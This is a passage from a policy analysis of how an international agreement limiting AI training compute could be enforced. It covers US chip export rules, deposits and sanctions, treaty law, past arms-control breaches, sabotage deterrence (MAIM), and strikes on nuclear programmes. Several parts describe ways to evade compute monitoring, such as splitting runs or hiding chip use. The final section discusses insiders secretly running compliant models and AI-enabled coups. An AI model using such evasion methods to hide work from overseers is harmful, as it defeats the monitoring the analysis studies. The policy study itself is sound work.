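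American lawyers doubt parts of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill giving it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation, and that the bill has not become law. BIS also now says that a 2023 restriction already covered data centres where a restricted company used over half of the computing power, and that companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about earlier deployments "contestable". A company that openly rented out chips in 2025 on the government's earlier advice could now be treated as an offender, which makes a promise of predictable penalties less credible.

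The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company that needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia could rent them in Virginia without one under this rule. That makes sense if Washington wants to monitor the customer or earn the revenue, but a compute agreement would have to limit the same training run in both places.

### A limit too small to check from outside

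At the power use assumed earlier, 758 H100s draw about 0.8 megawatts. Satellite detection has been shown to work only for sites above 10 megawatts, about 13 times as much. BIS's guidance of May 2025 had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, which outsiders can find. The new limit shifts enforcement to quantities of chips too small for them to detect. Even finding the building would not help much, because the violation depends on who uses the chips.

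Enforcement therefore depends on contracts, ownership records and honest data centres. This may work well against a large cloud company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips and has much to lose. A reseller set up for one deal has less to lose, and it can give false answers, collect rent for six months and close down, even if the seller has done everything the rule requires.

At 40% utilisation, a tenant just below the limit could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which MIRI would ban training, in about 38 days. It would need just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than a century to reach 10^27. The American rule would therefore restrict Chinese developers far more than Miotti's or Aguirre's proposal would, but it would still allow runs that MIRI would ban.

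### What stronger enforcement would gain

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, estimates how enforcement would change the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies. In one scenario, Washington bargains with Beijing and directs Chinese customers to rent from the large American cloud companies. In the other, Washington strictly enforces the remote-access rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences that let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China. Those licences date from a January 2026 Federal Register rule that caps a product's shipments to China at 50% of the amount sold for use in the United States.

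| US computing power as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium finds that with strict enforcement, American computing power in 2027 would be 12 times that of Chinese companies, instead of 6 times. The results for 2030 depend much more on how many chips China can make itself. Both scenarios assume that Washington stops smuggling and unregulated rental, which it has yet to do.

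The main objection to tighter controls is that they speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others argue that selling to China would keep it dependent on American technology. Rhodium treats Chinese production as a separate uncertainty, but if controls make it grow quickly, the right comparison for 2030 is between bargaining with slow growth in Chinese production and strict enforcement with fast growth. The American lead is five to one in both cases, so strict enforcement would not have widened it by then.

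It would still have gained a wider lead in 2027. Whether that outweighs the drawbacks depends on the earlier dispute over whether a lead in AI can be decisive. Anthropic and others who think AI may soon speed up its own development want to use the American advantage while it lasts, partly because they think it would allow the United States to slow down later. Those who expect gradual progress have more reason to worry about 2030. The objection also assumes that China would slow down its chip programme if it could buy more chips abroad. But Rhodium expects Beijing to stay committed to self-reliance even under a compromise.

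Retaliation is a more immediate constraint. Beijing opposed the November rule and has already shown that it can retaliate. In October 2025, soon after Washington extended the Entity List to affiliates, China announced sweeping licence requirements on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The two governments suspended both measures that November as part of a trade truce. Rhodium thinks that fear of retaliation will probably keep Washington on a middle path, not fully committed to either policy. In the basic condition, a violator that can threaten its accusers lowers r, the chance that they respond at all.

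Even strict enforcement of export controls would not keep China below a fixed limit on training compute. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips to China. If all of them were as fast as H100s and enforcement halved their number, China would still have more than five times the 100,000 needed for a 10^27 FLOP training run in 289 days. Export controls can slow a rival, but enforcing a ceiling on training requires a way to monitor what the remaining chips do.

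### What an agreement could add

A threat to cut off chips works only on a state that would otherwise receive them. The United States already denies China its best chips, so it has less left to withhold. An agreement could restore the threat by promising each member a regular supply for monitored sites and suspending deliveries after a breach. The promised supply would also give states a reason to join.

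Suspending chip sales, however, takes effect slowly. A state with 100,000 H100s could complete 10^26 FLOP in 29 days on the chips it already had, and the lack of new ones would not put it at a disadvantage until its rivals had installed better hardware. Suspension would be a stronger penalty if the installed chips also needed regular licence renewals to keep working. If the state had its own chip factories, suspension would mostly cost the suppliers their sales.

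An agreement could also deny chips to states that refuse to join. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer similarly restricted trade in those substances with non-members, and every UN member state has since joined. But many countries needed to import the chemicals or sell products made with them. A rule against selling AI chips to non-members would put much less pressure on China, if it stayed out and made its own chips, than on Indonesia or Brazil.

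Deposits would raise the penalty without requiring governments to make a sacrifice after the breach. Each member would place money or other assets with a custodian and lose them if an agreed body found a violation. Suppose a violator gains 100 if governments don't respond and suffers an ordinary penalty of 50 if they do. Suppose also that governments detect 60% of violations in time and respond to half of those. Cheating is then worth 55 on average. If the violator loses its deposit only when governments respond, the deposit has to exceed 183 to deter cheating. If the custodian pays out after 90% of the violations detected in time, whether or not governments do anything else, a deposit of about 102 is enough. A deposit can also punish a violation found years later, when the violator may be too strong for other penalties.

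The custodian has to be willing and legally able to pay out. In February 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, but then argued for years about whether they could lawfully take the money. Russia had left the reserves within their reach and invaded Ukraine anyway, perhaps because it didn't expect the freeze or thought the war worth the cost. A compute agreement would need to state in advance who decides on forfeiture and where the money goes. The sums would also have to be very large, since a government that expects superintelligence to make it dominant will care little about losing $20 billion.

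Automatic sanctions affect r more directly. They take effect after a finding unless members vote to stop them, so hesitation no longer protects the violator. However, sanctions based on a mistaken finding would take effect just as easily. In the earlier example, a site flagged by two independent sources had a 62% chance of being covert, so automatic sanctions based on those flags would fall on an innocent operator or state in 38% of such cases. Members could reasonably suspend new chip deliveries at that level of confidence, since they can resume them later, but require a finding by on-site inspectors before a deposit is forfeited.

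### Remedies that already exist in law

Members of a treaty can respond to a serious breach even if the treaty has no clause allowing it. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a material breach as a repudiation the Convention doesn't allow, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Secretly training a forbidden model would almost certainly qualify. If the treaty is between two states, the other state may then suspend or end it. If it has more members, all the other members may suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. A single state may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every member's position, as breaches of disarmament treaties are usually thought to do.

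The procedure can be slow, because a state normally has to give at least three months' notice, though it can shorten this in cases of special urgency. A state may also lose the right to invoke the breach if it knows the facts and behaves as though it accepts them, so a government that stays quiet to preserve good relations risks weakening its case. Suspension is Iklé's restorative response, which frees the other parties to train their own models but takes nothing from the violator. It is of little use to states that think such models could kill everyone.

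Countermeasures, under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state may take to make the violator comply again, such as ceasing to perform a separate trade agreement. The injured state must first call on the violator to comply, announce the measures and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. The measures may not involve force, must be proportionate to the injury, should be reversible as far as possible, and must end once the violator complies.

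Proportion is hard to judge after a secret training run that may have caused no damage yet, because the injured government would stress the danger and the violator would reply that nobody had been hurt. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong government also breaks the law itself. The articles leave open how far states that are not directly injured may join in, which matters if the violator is large and its victim small. Refusing to sell chips usually avoids these problems, because a state needs no special justification for stopping trade that it never promised to continue.

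### Three violations and what followed

These remedies have a poor record. In the table, the delay runs from the start of the breach to the first public or formal accusation.

| Case | Breach began | Accusation | Delay | Penalty | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian missile under the INF Treaty | 2008, by the American account | July 2014 | About 6 years | Blacklisting of two manufacturers in 2017; suspension of the treaty in 2019 | Russia kept the missile |
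| Soviet biological weapons | March 1975 | March 1980 | 5 years | None under the treaty | The programme continued for more than a decade |
| Iran's breach of nuclear limits | July 2019 | January 2020 | 6 months | Return of UN sanctions in September 2025 | Iran rejected them and reduced its cooperation with inspectors |

The 1987 INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In November 2018 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, described how Russia had hidden its tests of a missile called the 9M729. Russia first fired the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships, and then fired it from a mobile launcher over less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked permissible by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile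 missile of banned range. A developer could similarly divide a forbidden training run into jobs that each looked routine.

Russia denied the violation, said the missile's range was below 500 kilometres, and accused the United States of violating the treaty itself. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so no neutral inspector could settle the dispute. The United States added two Russian manufacturers to the Entity List in December 2017, suspended the treaty in February 2019 and left it that August. The listing put little pressure on the manufacturers because they depended on the Russian state rather than on American suppliers. Leaving the treaty let the United States build such missiles too, but it also let Russia openly deploy the missile it had developed in secret. Another reason for leaving was that the treaty did not bind China.

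The Soviet biological weapons programme is a worse precedent, because the Soviet Union escaped punishment almost entirely. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975 with no inspectors, and the Soviet Union was one of its three official depositaries. The Soviet government was already expanding a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the outbreak publicly in March 1980, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

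Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. That delay is a reason not to rely on the earlier estimate that a secret shared by 1,000 people would almost certainly come out within a year. Britain and the United States then raised the programme privately with Moscow, partly to avoid damaging Mikhail Gorbachev and the arms talks under way. The convention let any member complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto and no member complained. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Joint visits followed but later stopped, and the United States still says that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

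Fear also played a part. Ken Alibek, a leader of the programme who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans had a secret programme too. The United States had ended its programme in 1969, but the convention gave it no way to prove this. A stronger penalty alone might not have changed their minds.

The Iranian case tested automatic sanctions. The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran but let any participant start a 30-day countdown to their return. Only a new Security Council resolution could stop the countdown, so a veto of that resolution would bring the sanctions back. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and in 2019 Iran began to exceed the deal's limits on enriched uranium. Iran did so openly, so the case did not test detection. Britain, France and Germany made a formal complaint within six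 months but did not start the countdown until 28 August 2025. That was after American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June and shortly before the three countries' right to start it expired in October.

The mechanism then worked as its drafters intended. Russia and China could not stop it, and the sanctions returned a month later. But someone had to start it, and that happened more than five years after the formal complaint. When the United States tried in 2020, most of the Security Council said it had given up the right to do so by leaving the deal. A compute agreement could let its technical body decide when to start penalties, since the IAEA's inspectors had documented Iran's breaches throughout.

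Iran, Russia and China said the restored sanctions had no legal force. American sanctions had already cut much of Iran's trade, so the restored ones had less trade left to cut, just as a threat to stop chip sales has less effect on a country that already can't buy chips. Iran also declared that a recent arrangement for the return of inspectors no longer applied, so the penalty reduced what outsiders could see of its nuclear programme. A compute agreement could try to prevent this by holding back part of a violator's chip supply or deposit and returning it only if inspectors stay in the data centres.

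## Sabotage and military force

Sanctions may take years to hurt a violator, while a forbidden training run can finish in days. A government could instead try to wreck the project by hacking, sabotaging or bombing it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that great powers already have reason to threaten this, with or without a treaty. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, neither power bids for sole control of superintelligence because its rival would disable the project first. The paper says that it describes a situation that may soon exist and does not advocate attacks, although it also proposes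 ways to make the standoff stable.

The idea of bombing data centres predates MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that in 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose signatories would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Yudkowsky meant force to back up an agreement, but under MAIM the threat of sabotage could deter states without one.

MAIM depends on five premises. Rivals must be able to see a dangerous project, be able to disable it, and dare to do so. The target must then prefer stopping to escalating, and both sides must know in advance what would trigger an attack.

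### Seeing the project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to follow each other's AI projects through espionage, and claim that satellites can easily spot undeclared data centres. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this would not be enough. Chips and buildings are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as a larger cluster. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. A breakthrough could also come too fast for spies to report it, and they would have to watch a dozen or more American laboratories, many with several sites. Spying can itself cause a crisis, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also be stealing the means to get there first.

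These gaps could lead to both false alarms and missed threats. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the US government might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and attack. If American spies missed a new model architecture, China might win the race before anyone reacted. Each government would also know that the other might attack because of a false alarm, which would give both a reason to attack first.

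Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang partly anticipated the criticism. They want states to learn to tell destabilising projects from ordinary AI services, and expect AI to help with inspections later. AI Frontiers replies that these tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late. It still considers MAIM a useful starting point if governments track more indicators and agree on clear thresholds for action.

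A compute agreement would remove part of the difficulty, because an undeclared cluster would be a violation whatever its owner had achieved with it. But nobody could target the cluster without first finding it, and satellites have proved reliable only for sites above about 10 megawatts. MAIM therefore offers the least protection against small projects in places nobody suspects, which are the violations this kind of agreement most needs to deter.

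### Disabling it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a series of increasingly severe attacks. A state might begin with covert sabotage, such as bribing an employee to corrupt training data, then move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and then to missiles. Large training runs look vulnerable to the less severe attacks because they need thousands of machines to work together for weeks.

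*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence and cooperation over a race, warns that the milder options, covert sabotage and cyberattacks, may stop working if AI makes computer security much better. States could then threaten only missile strikes, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing the models, yet weak enough for rival states to see inside the projects and sabotage them. Nobody knows whether any level of security meets both conditions, and a company that improved its defences for good reasons could upset the balance.

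A project discovered late is even harder to disable, because a finished model is only a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit connection could send it abroad in about 27 minutes. Destroying the data centre after that would leave the violator with fewer chips to run the model, but the violator would still have it.

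Even an attack during training may only slow the project, because developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s need 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. If bombs destroyed them all on day 20, a violator with a saved copy and 1,000 spare H100s elsewhere could finish in another 90 days. With 5,000 spare chips, it would need only 18 days. An attacker therefore has to find the spare chips and the copies as well as the main site, and the violator has good reason to keep them in separate places.

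### How long destroying compute would delay a country

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how much later the United States or China would reach a given level of effective compute if the other attacked its whole AI industry. Effective compute counts better algorithms as though they were additional chips. The model assumes that global compute keeps growing in line with a published forecast and that more compute speeds up algorithmic research. It puts China's share of world compute at about 14%, falling to 9% by the time of the strike as the United States suppresses smuggling and remote rental.

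The results suggest a delay of roughly one to five years, depending on when the attack comes and what it hits:

- Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's existing compute once has little effect, because new chips soon replace the old ones.
- Destroying the most advanced chip factories and packaging plants can cause a delay nearly ten times as long. It works best early, before the defender has installed most of the chips it needs.
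- Hitting both does not add much to the longest possible delay, but it keeps the attack effective for longer.
- Destroying 90% of existing compute and then 90% of all new compute every month works much better, but amounts to a continuing war.

In none of these scenarios did an attack in the last year before superintelligence buy more than three years.

One round of strikes achieves little because the country can keep adding compute. For example, a country might have 100 units of compute and expect to have 200 after one year and 400 after two. If an attack destroys 90 units but construction continues as planned, the country will have 110 units after one year and 310 after two, which is more than three quarters of the level planned for that year.

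Nationalisation offsets much of the remaining loss. In the model, the leading developer uses 37% of its compute to serve customers before the attack. Afterwards, the government gives it 90% of the surviving chips, and it uses them all for research. If the developer held 20 of the country's 100 units before the attack, it had 12.6 for research. After an attack that destroyed 90 units, it would receive 9 of the remaining 10, so its research compute would fall by less than a third. After an attack that destroyed only 50, it would receive 45, more than three times its earlier research compute. In the model, nationalisation nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack on data centres and factories, and a weak attack on chip factories alone can leave the leading project better off.

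Several assumptions favour the defender. The model assumes the country pays for its full construction plan while under attack, although private investors would probably withdraw and leave the government to fund it. It also counts only damage to compute, not the loss of engineers or power stations. On the other hand, the attacker would need to hit several dozen sites on a nuclear power's territory. This would be especially hard for China, which would have more targets to destroy and forces less able to reach them. Bombing the factories that supply American companies would also cut off many of China's own chips.

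The estimate applies to an open race, where the defender can buy replacements freely. Under an agreement that monitored chip factories and restricted research, new chips would be hard to get and algorithms would improve less, so an attack that destroyed a violator's entire hidden stock could delay it for much longer. But those restrictions would keep working only if the agreement survived the attack.

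### Daring to strike

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason that no great power would wait passively while a rival gained the means to dominate it. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja repeat the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, where they say that capable nations would probably threaten any project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also attributes the expected attacks to fear for national survival.

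However, attacking a nuclear power also endangers the attacker's survival. If a leader thinks that a rival's project has a 30% chance of ending in lasting domination, and that a strike has a 50% chance of preventing this, the strike would lower the risk by 15 percentage points. If domination would be as bad as a major war, the strike is worthwhile only if it has less than a 15% chance of starting one. A strike that only delays the project by a year reduces the risk of domination by less, so the acceptable risk of war is lower.

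Doubt about the target further lowers the risk of war that the leader in this example should accept. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspected sites, a site flagged by two independent sources had a 62% chance of being covert, which would reduce the acceptable risk to about 9%. The calculation also leaves out the harm of bombing an innocent site. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa factory in Khartoum, which the United States accused of helping to make nerve gas. The factory made medicines, and the case for the attack looked weaker as outsiders examined it. A government that bombed a commercial data centre on similar evidence would be the aggressor, and the real violator would have a new reason to refuse inspections.

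Supporters of MAIM can reply that states would seldom have to start with missile strikes. A hacker who covertly corrupts a training run takes a much smaller risk, and the victim may never be sure that sabotage occurred. But if the victim blames faulty software, the sabotage delays the project without showing anyone that violations have consequences. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that governments may also be too slow to develop the necessary methods, and that it is unclear whether world leaders would use them.

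### Stopping or escalating

A state whose project has just been sabotaged might give up, hide it better or hit back. *Against racing to AGI* predicts restraint, because mutual threats slow both sides down and make a race less attractive. The model of destroying compute suggests instead that a government that survived an attack would have proof that its rival was dangerous, and might move its best researchers into fortified sites under military control. It might also tell them to develop AI that could defeat the next attack.

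MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. Wildeford observes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that mutual assured destruction works because a nuclear attack is highly likely to bring devastating retaliation. A country whose superintelligence project is sabotaged may lose little more than some hardware, and it might succeed next time. To discourage it, rivals have to keep finding and sabotaging its projects, because it needs only one to escape them.

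Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to limit escalation by making the ladder of responses clear in advance and building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. Building away from cities would help only with declared sites. A covert violator may prefer a basement in a crowded district because bombing it would be hard to justify.

Secrecy can also make it easier to back down. A leader who has denied that a project exists can abandon it quietly after an attack, unlike one who has openly staked national prestige on it.

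Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two researchers at RAND, suggest making attacks less useful instead of more credible. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they recommend making AI systems and their supporting industries resilient, so that neither side expects to gain much from striking first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience conflicts directly with MAIM, which needs projects to remain vulnerable. Resilience makes a panicked attack less likely, but it also protects a cheater, so it suits an agreement only if inspectors can see what the protected data centres are doing.

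### Knowing where the line is

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, because a government can tell whether a nuclear weapon has exploded on its territory, but AI development has no comparable event. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A laboratory could hand over that research gradually, so two governments might disagree in good faith about whether it had begun. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, deterrence works only if the red line is one that others can monitor, that everyone has heard about and that relates to the danger.

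Limits on compute are much clearer, because a training run either exceeds MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP or it doesn't, and a cluster is either declared or not. But a clear limit may be far from the point of actual danger. At 40% utilisation, about 290 H100s can exceed MIRI's limit in 100 days, and few people would think a war over 290 chips reasonable. A state that doubts the threat may exceed a low limit repeatedly to test it, and each unpunished violation makes the next threat less credible. Drafters could set two limits, a low one that leads to inspections and penalties and a much higher one that might justify sabotage.

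A hidden project adds another complication because the violator knows it has broken the agreement but can't tell whether its rivals know. If they stay silent to protect a source, the violator may conclude that it is safe and continue. A private warning that names the building, given before any attack, would show the violator that it had been discovered, but would also give it a chance to move the chips.

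### MIRI's protective actions

MIRI's draft treaty sets out threats of this kind as written rules. Scher and colleagues write that similar agreements usually leave the possibility of force unstated. They chose to state it because deterrence is central to their agreement and because written conditions make misuse easier to recognise.

Article XII lets a member take "protective actions" on credible evidence that a state or private group is conducting, or imminently intends to conduct, activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The target may be inside or outside the agreement, and a state that withdraws can still be targeted. The member may use cyber sabotage, seize chip clusters, launch military strikes on AI hardware and physically disable facilities that directly support the project. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last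 resort. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

The article contains several safeguards:

- The attacker must limit harm to civilians and essential services where practical, and may not use the action to seize territory, change a regime or take resources.
- It must publish a statement, at the start or as soon as security allows, that identifies the targets, explains the purpose and sets out the conditions for stopping.
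- It must stop once the agreement's technical body certifies that the activity has ended, once the hardware has verifiably been surrendered or destroyed, or once the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed.
- Other members promise not to treat an action that meets these requirements as aggression or to retaliate for it.
- The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards and can respond to an unjustified one with measures that include sanctions.

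Members could use the exception for emergencies to bypass much of this process. A training run that takes three days leaves no time for milder penalties such as visa bans, so a member could call almost any violation urgent. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for settling disputes in the hope that members will wait for a ruling, but accept that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself as it sees fit.

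Review is weak for the same reason that inspections are. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre under MIRI's draft, the Council could not condemn the attack without the US vote. The version in If Anyone Builds It lets a majority of 15 members decide and has the council report to all the parties. But its presumption about motive means that even a violation involving a few hundred chips could permit force, limited only by the requirements of necessity and proportion.

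The certification rule depends on inspectors being able to enter the site after an attack. A government that has just been bombed may refuse to let them in, which would leave the attacker to decide when the threat has ended.

### The law on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other's territorial integrity or political independence. The Charter allows two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto this. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

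Training an AI model is not an armed attack, so a government that bombed a data centre would have to claim a right to act before an attack happened. Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence may begin. On the strictest reading of Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state has to wait until an attack has started. Many governments and lawyers accept a right to act against an imminent attack. They often cite the 1837 *Caroline* affair, after which US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time for deliberation. In 2002 the US government went further and claimed a right to act against serious threats even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Most states have rejected this claim because it would let any government attack a rival that was merely growing stronger.

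A secret training run fits most easily under the broadest view of self-defence, because months may pass between the run and any harm, and the model may never be used against anyone. Scher and colleagues argue in Article XII that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive self-defence. Some lawyers ask whether a state is facing its last opportunity to act. If superintelligence would kill everyone as soon as it existed, that opportunity would come before training ended. But they normally ask this about an enemy who intends to attack, and a developer that sincerely believes its model will cure diseases has no such intention.

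MAIM has a legal problem even if nobody attacks, since the Charter also forbids threats of force. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that threatening force is unlawful if using it in the same circumstances would be. It is less clear whether cyber sabotage counts as force. An operation that makes machines destroy themselves probably does, but corrupting a file may not, though it may still break other rules, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs.

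States might try to solve this problem by consenting to the use of force in a treaty. A state's consent makes the presence of foreign troops on its territory lawful, within the limits it sets. Consent given years in advance is more doubtful, because a government that objects at the time of an attack has arguably withdrawn it. Article 103 of the UN Charter also gives obligations under the Charter priority over those in any other treaty. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may opt out, is void. Lawyers widely regard the ban on aggression as such a norm, but they disagree about whether a narrow advance consent would conflict with it.

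Drafters can find some support in past treaties, but also a warning. The African Union's founding act gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in grave circumstances such as genocide, but only if the assembly of its members decides to. The 1960 treaty guaranteeing Cyprus's independence gave Britain, Greece and Turkey each the right to act alone if they could not act together. Turkey invoked that right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers, and Turkish troops are still on the island. A compute agreement would be legally safer if it required a collective decision before any use of force, but that would take time and bring back the veto.

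A state that hasn't joined a treaty hasn't consented to its terms, so Article XII would give a member that attacked a non-member political support from other members but no new legal right.

### Strikes and sabotage against nuclear programmes

States have attacked nuclear programmes several times, which makes these the best available evidence on what force might achieve against secret compute.

| Case | Quality of the intelligence | Delay | What the target did next |
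|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Location certain, purpose disputed | The reactor never ran; effect on a bomb disputed | Began a larger secret programme |
| Syrian reactor, 2007 | Strong on the reactor, weaker on a weapons programme | Apparently permanent | Denied everything and cleared the site |
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Extremely detailed | Estimates from months to about two years | Replaced the machines and kept enriching |
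| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Main sites well known, intentions disputed | Early American estimates from months to two years | Retaliated and restricted inspections |
| Strikes on Iran, 2026 | Uncertain, with inspectors largely shut out | Not established | Retaliated across the region |

Israel had no trouble finding Osirak, because Iraq had bought the reactor openly from France and accepted international inspections. It was harder to tell what Iraq wanted it for. The reactor was not well suited to making plutonium for bombs, and inspectors and French technicians would have had a good chance of noticing an attempt. Israel destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

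Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, so in that sense the raid succeeded. But Saddam Hussein's government then put far more people and money into enriching uranium in secret, and the outside world learned the extent of this only after the 1991 Gulf War. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb by then. Nobody can settle this, but the attack did lead Iraq to replace a project that foreigners could watch with a secret one. A strike on a declared data centre could likewise lead a government to move its AI computing to hidden sites.

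The Syrian case most closely resembles that of a hidden data centre. Early in 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside a building near Deir ez-Zor that Syria had disguised and never declared. American intelligence agencies were highly confident that it was a reactor, but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, partly because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium. For that reason President George W. Bush declined to attack, and Israel bombed the building in September.

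Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have tried again. Israel helped by saying nothing officially until 2018, which let President Bashar al-Assad pretend he had lost nothing important. MIRI's rule on public statements would make such silence harder. The rule protects other states against secret or dishonest attacks, but it might push a target into retaliating to save face. The article allows a delay for security, and drafters could extend this to cases where silence would help end the crisis.

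Stuxnet shows what sabotage can do with excellent intelligence. The worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, was written for the equipment at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 machines there. Iran replaced them, and its output of enriched uranium continued to rise. The worm also spread to computers around the world, which let outside researchers analyse it and publish how it worked. Similarly, a saboteur who uses a hidden flaw against one data centre may be unable to use it against the next, because defenders will repair it everywhere.

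In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its nuclear scientists. Nine days later, the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The attackers knew these sites well, partly because international inspectors had worked there for years. Iran's intentions were less certain. In March, American intelligence still assessed that Iran was not building a weapon.

A preliminary American intelligence assessment found that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years. The length of the delay depended largely on what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the attacks, and by the end of 2025 the agency still could not verify where the uranium was. A copied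 AI model poses a similar problem, because in both cases attackers can destroy the machinery that made the product without knowing whether they have destroyed the product itself.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, although President Trump had said that the earlier strikes "obliterated" the nuclear sites. The second campaign went far beyond nuclear facilities and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American bases in the region. Under MIRI's rules, an attack that aimed to change the regime would not qualify as a protective action, whatever its effect on the nuclear programme. The second campaign also interrupted whatever Iran was rebuilding, so it is now impossible to measure how long the first would have delayed the programme. No estimate of the combined delay based on full inspections appears to be public.

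## When the violator is an AI developer

A government that finds a forbidden training run inside its own borders can send officials with a warrant instead of bombing the site. In that respect, a company seems easier to deal with than a state, but its violation can be hard to detect. A developer usually holds its chips lawfully and in plain view, so inspectors could account for every chip and still miss the violation, because the developer is hiding what the chips are doing or who commands them.

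### Who hides what from whom

Suppose a developer has a million H100s and tells its regulator that 400,000 of them serve customers. Management secretly uses 100,000 of those 400,000 to train a new model. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, the training run reaches 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Many employees know about the run, but the regulator doesn't.

In an insider takeover, a chief executive or a few engineers with administrator rights use the company's chips for their own ends and deceive the board, their colleagues and the state. They may not need to train anything. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that, for research, developers often keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. Insiders could run thousands of copies of such a model on chips that the company's records list as assigned to customers. An agreement that counted only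 training FLOP would not forbid this.

When a government secretly orders a developer to do work the agreement forbids, and the executives keep quiet, the authority that would normally investigate already knows. The work is hidden from the other parties to the agreement, and often from the legislature and most of the company's staff.

### Why a small group might try

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the fullest account of insider takeovers and secret state direction. They point out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order, and that AI able to do these jobs would remove that check. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI projects, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

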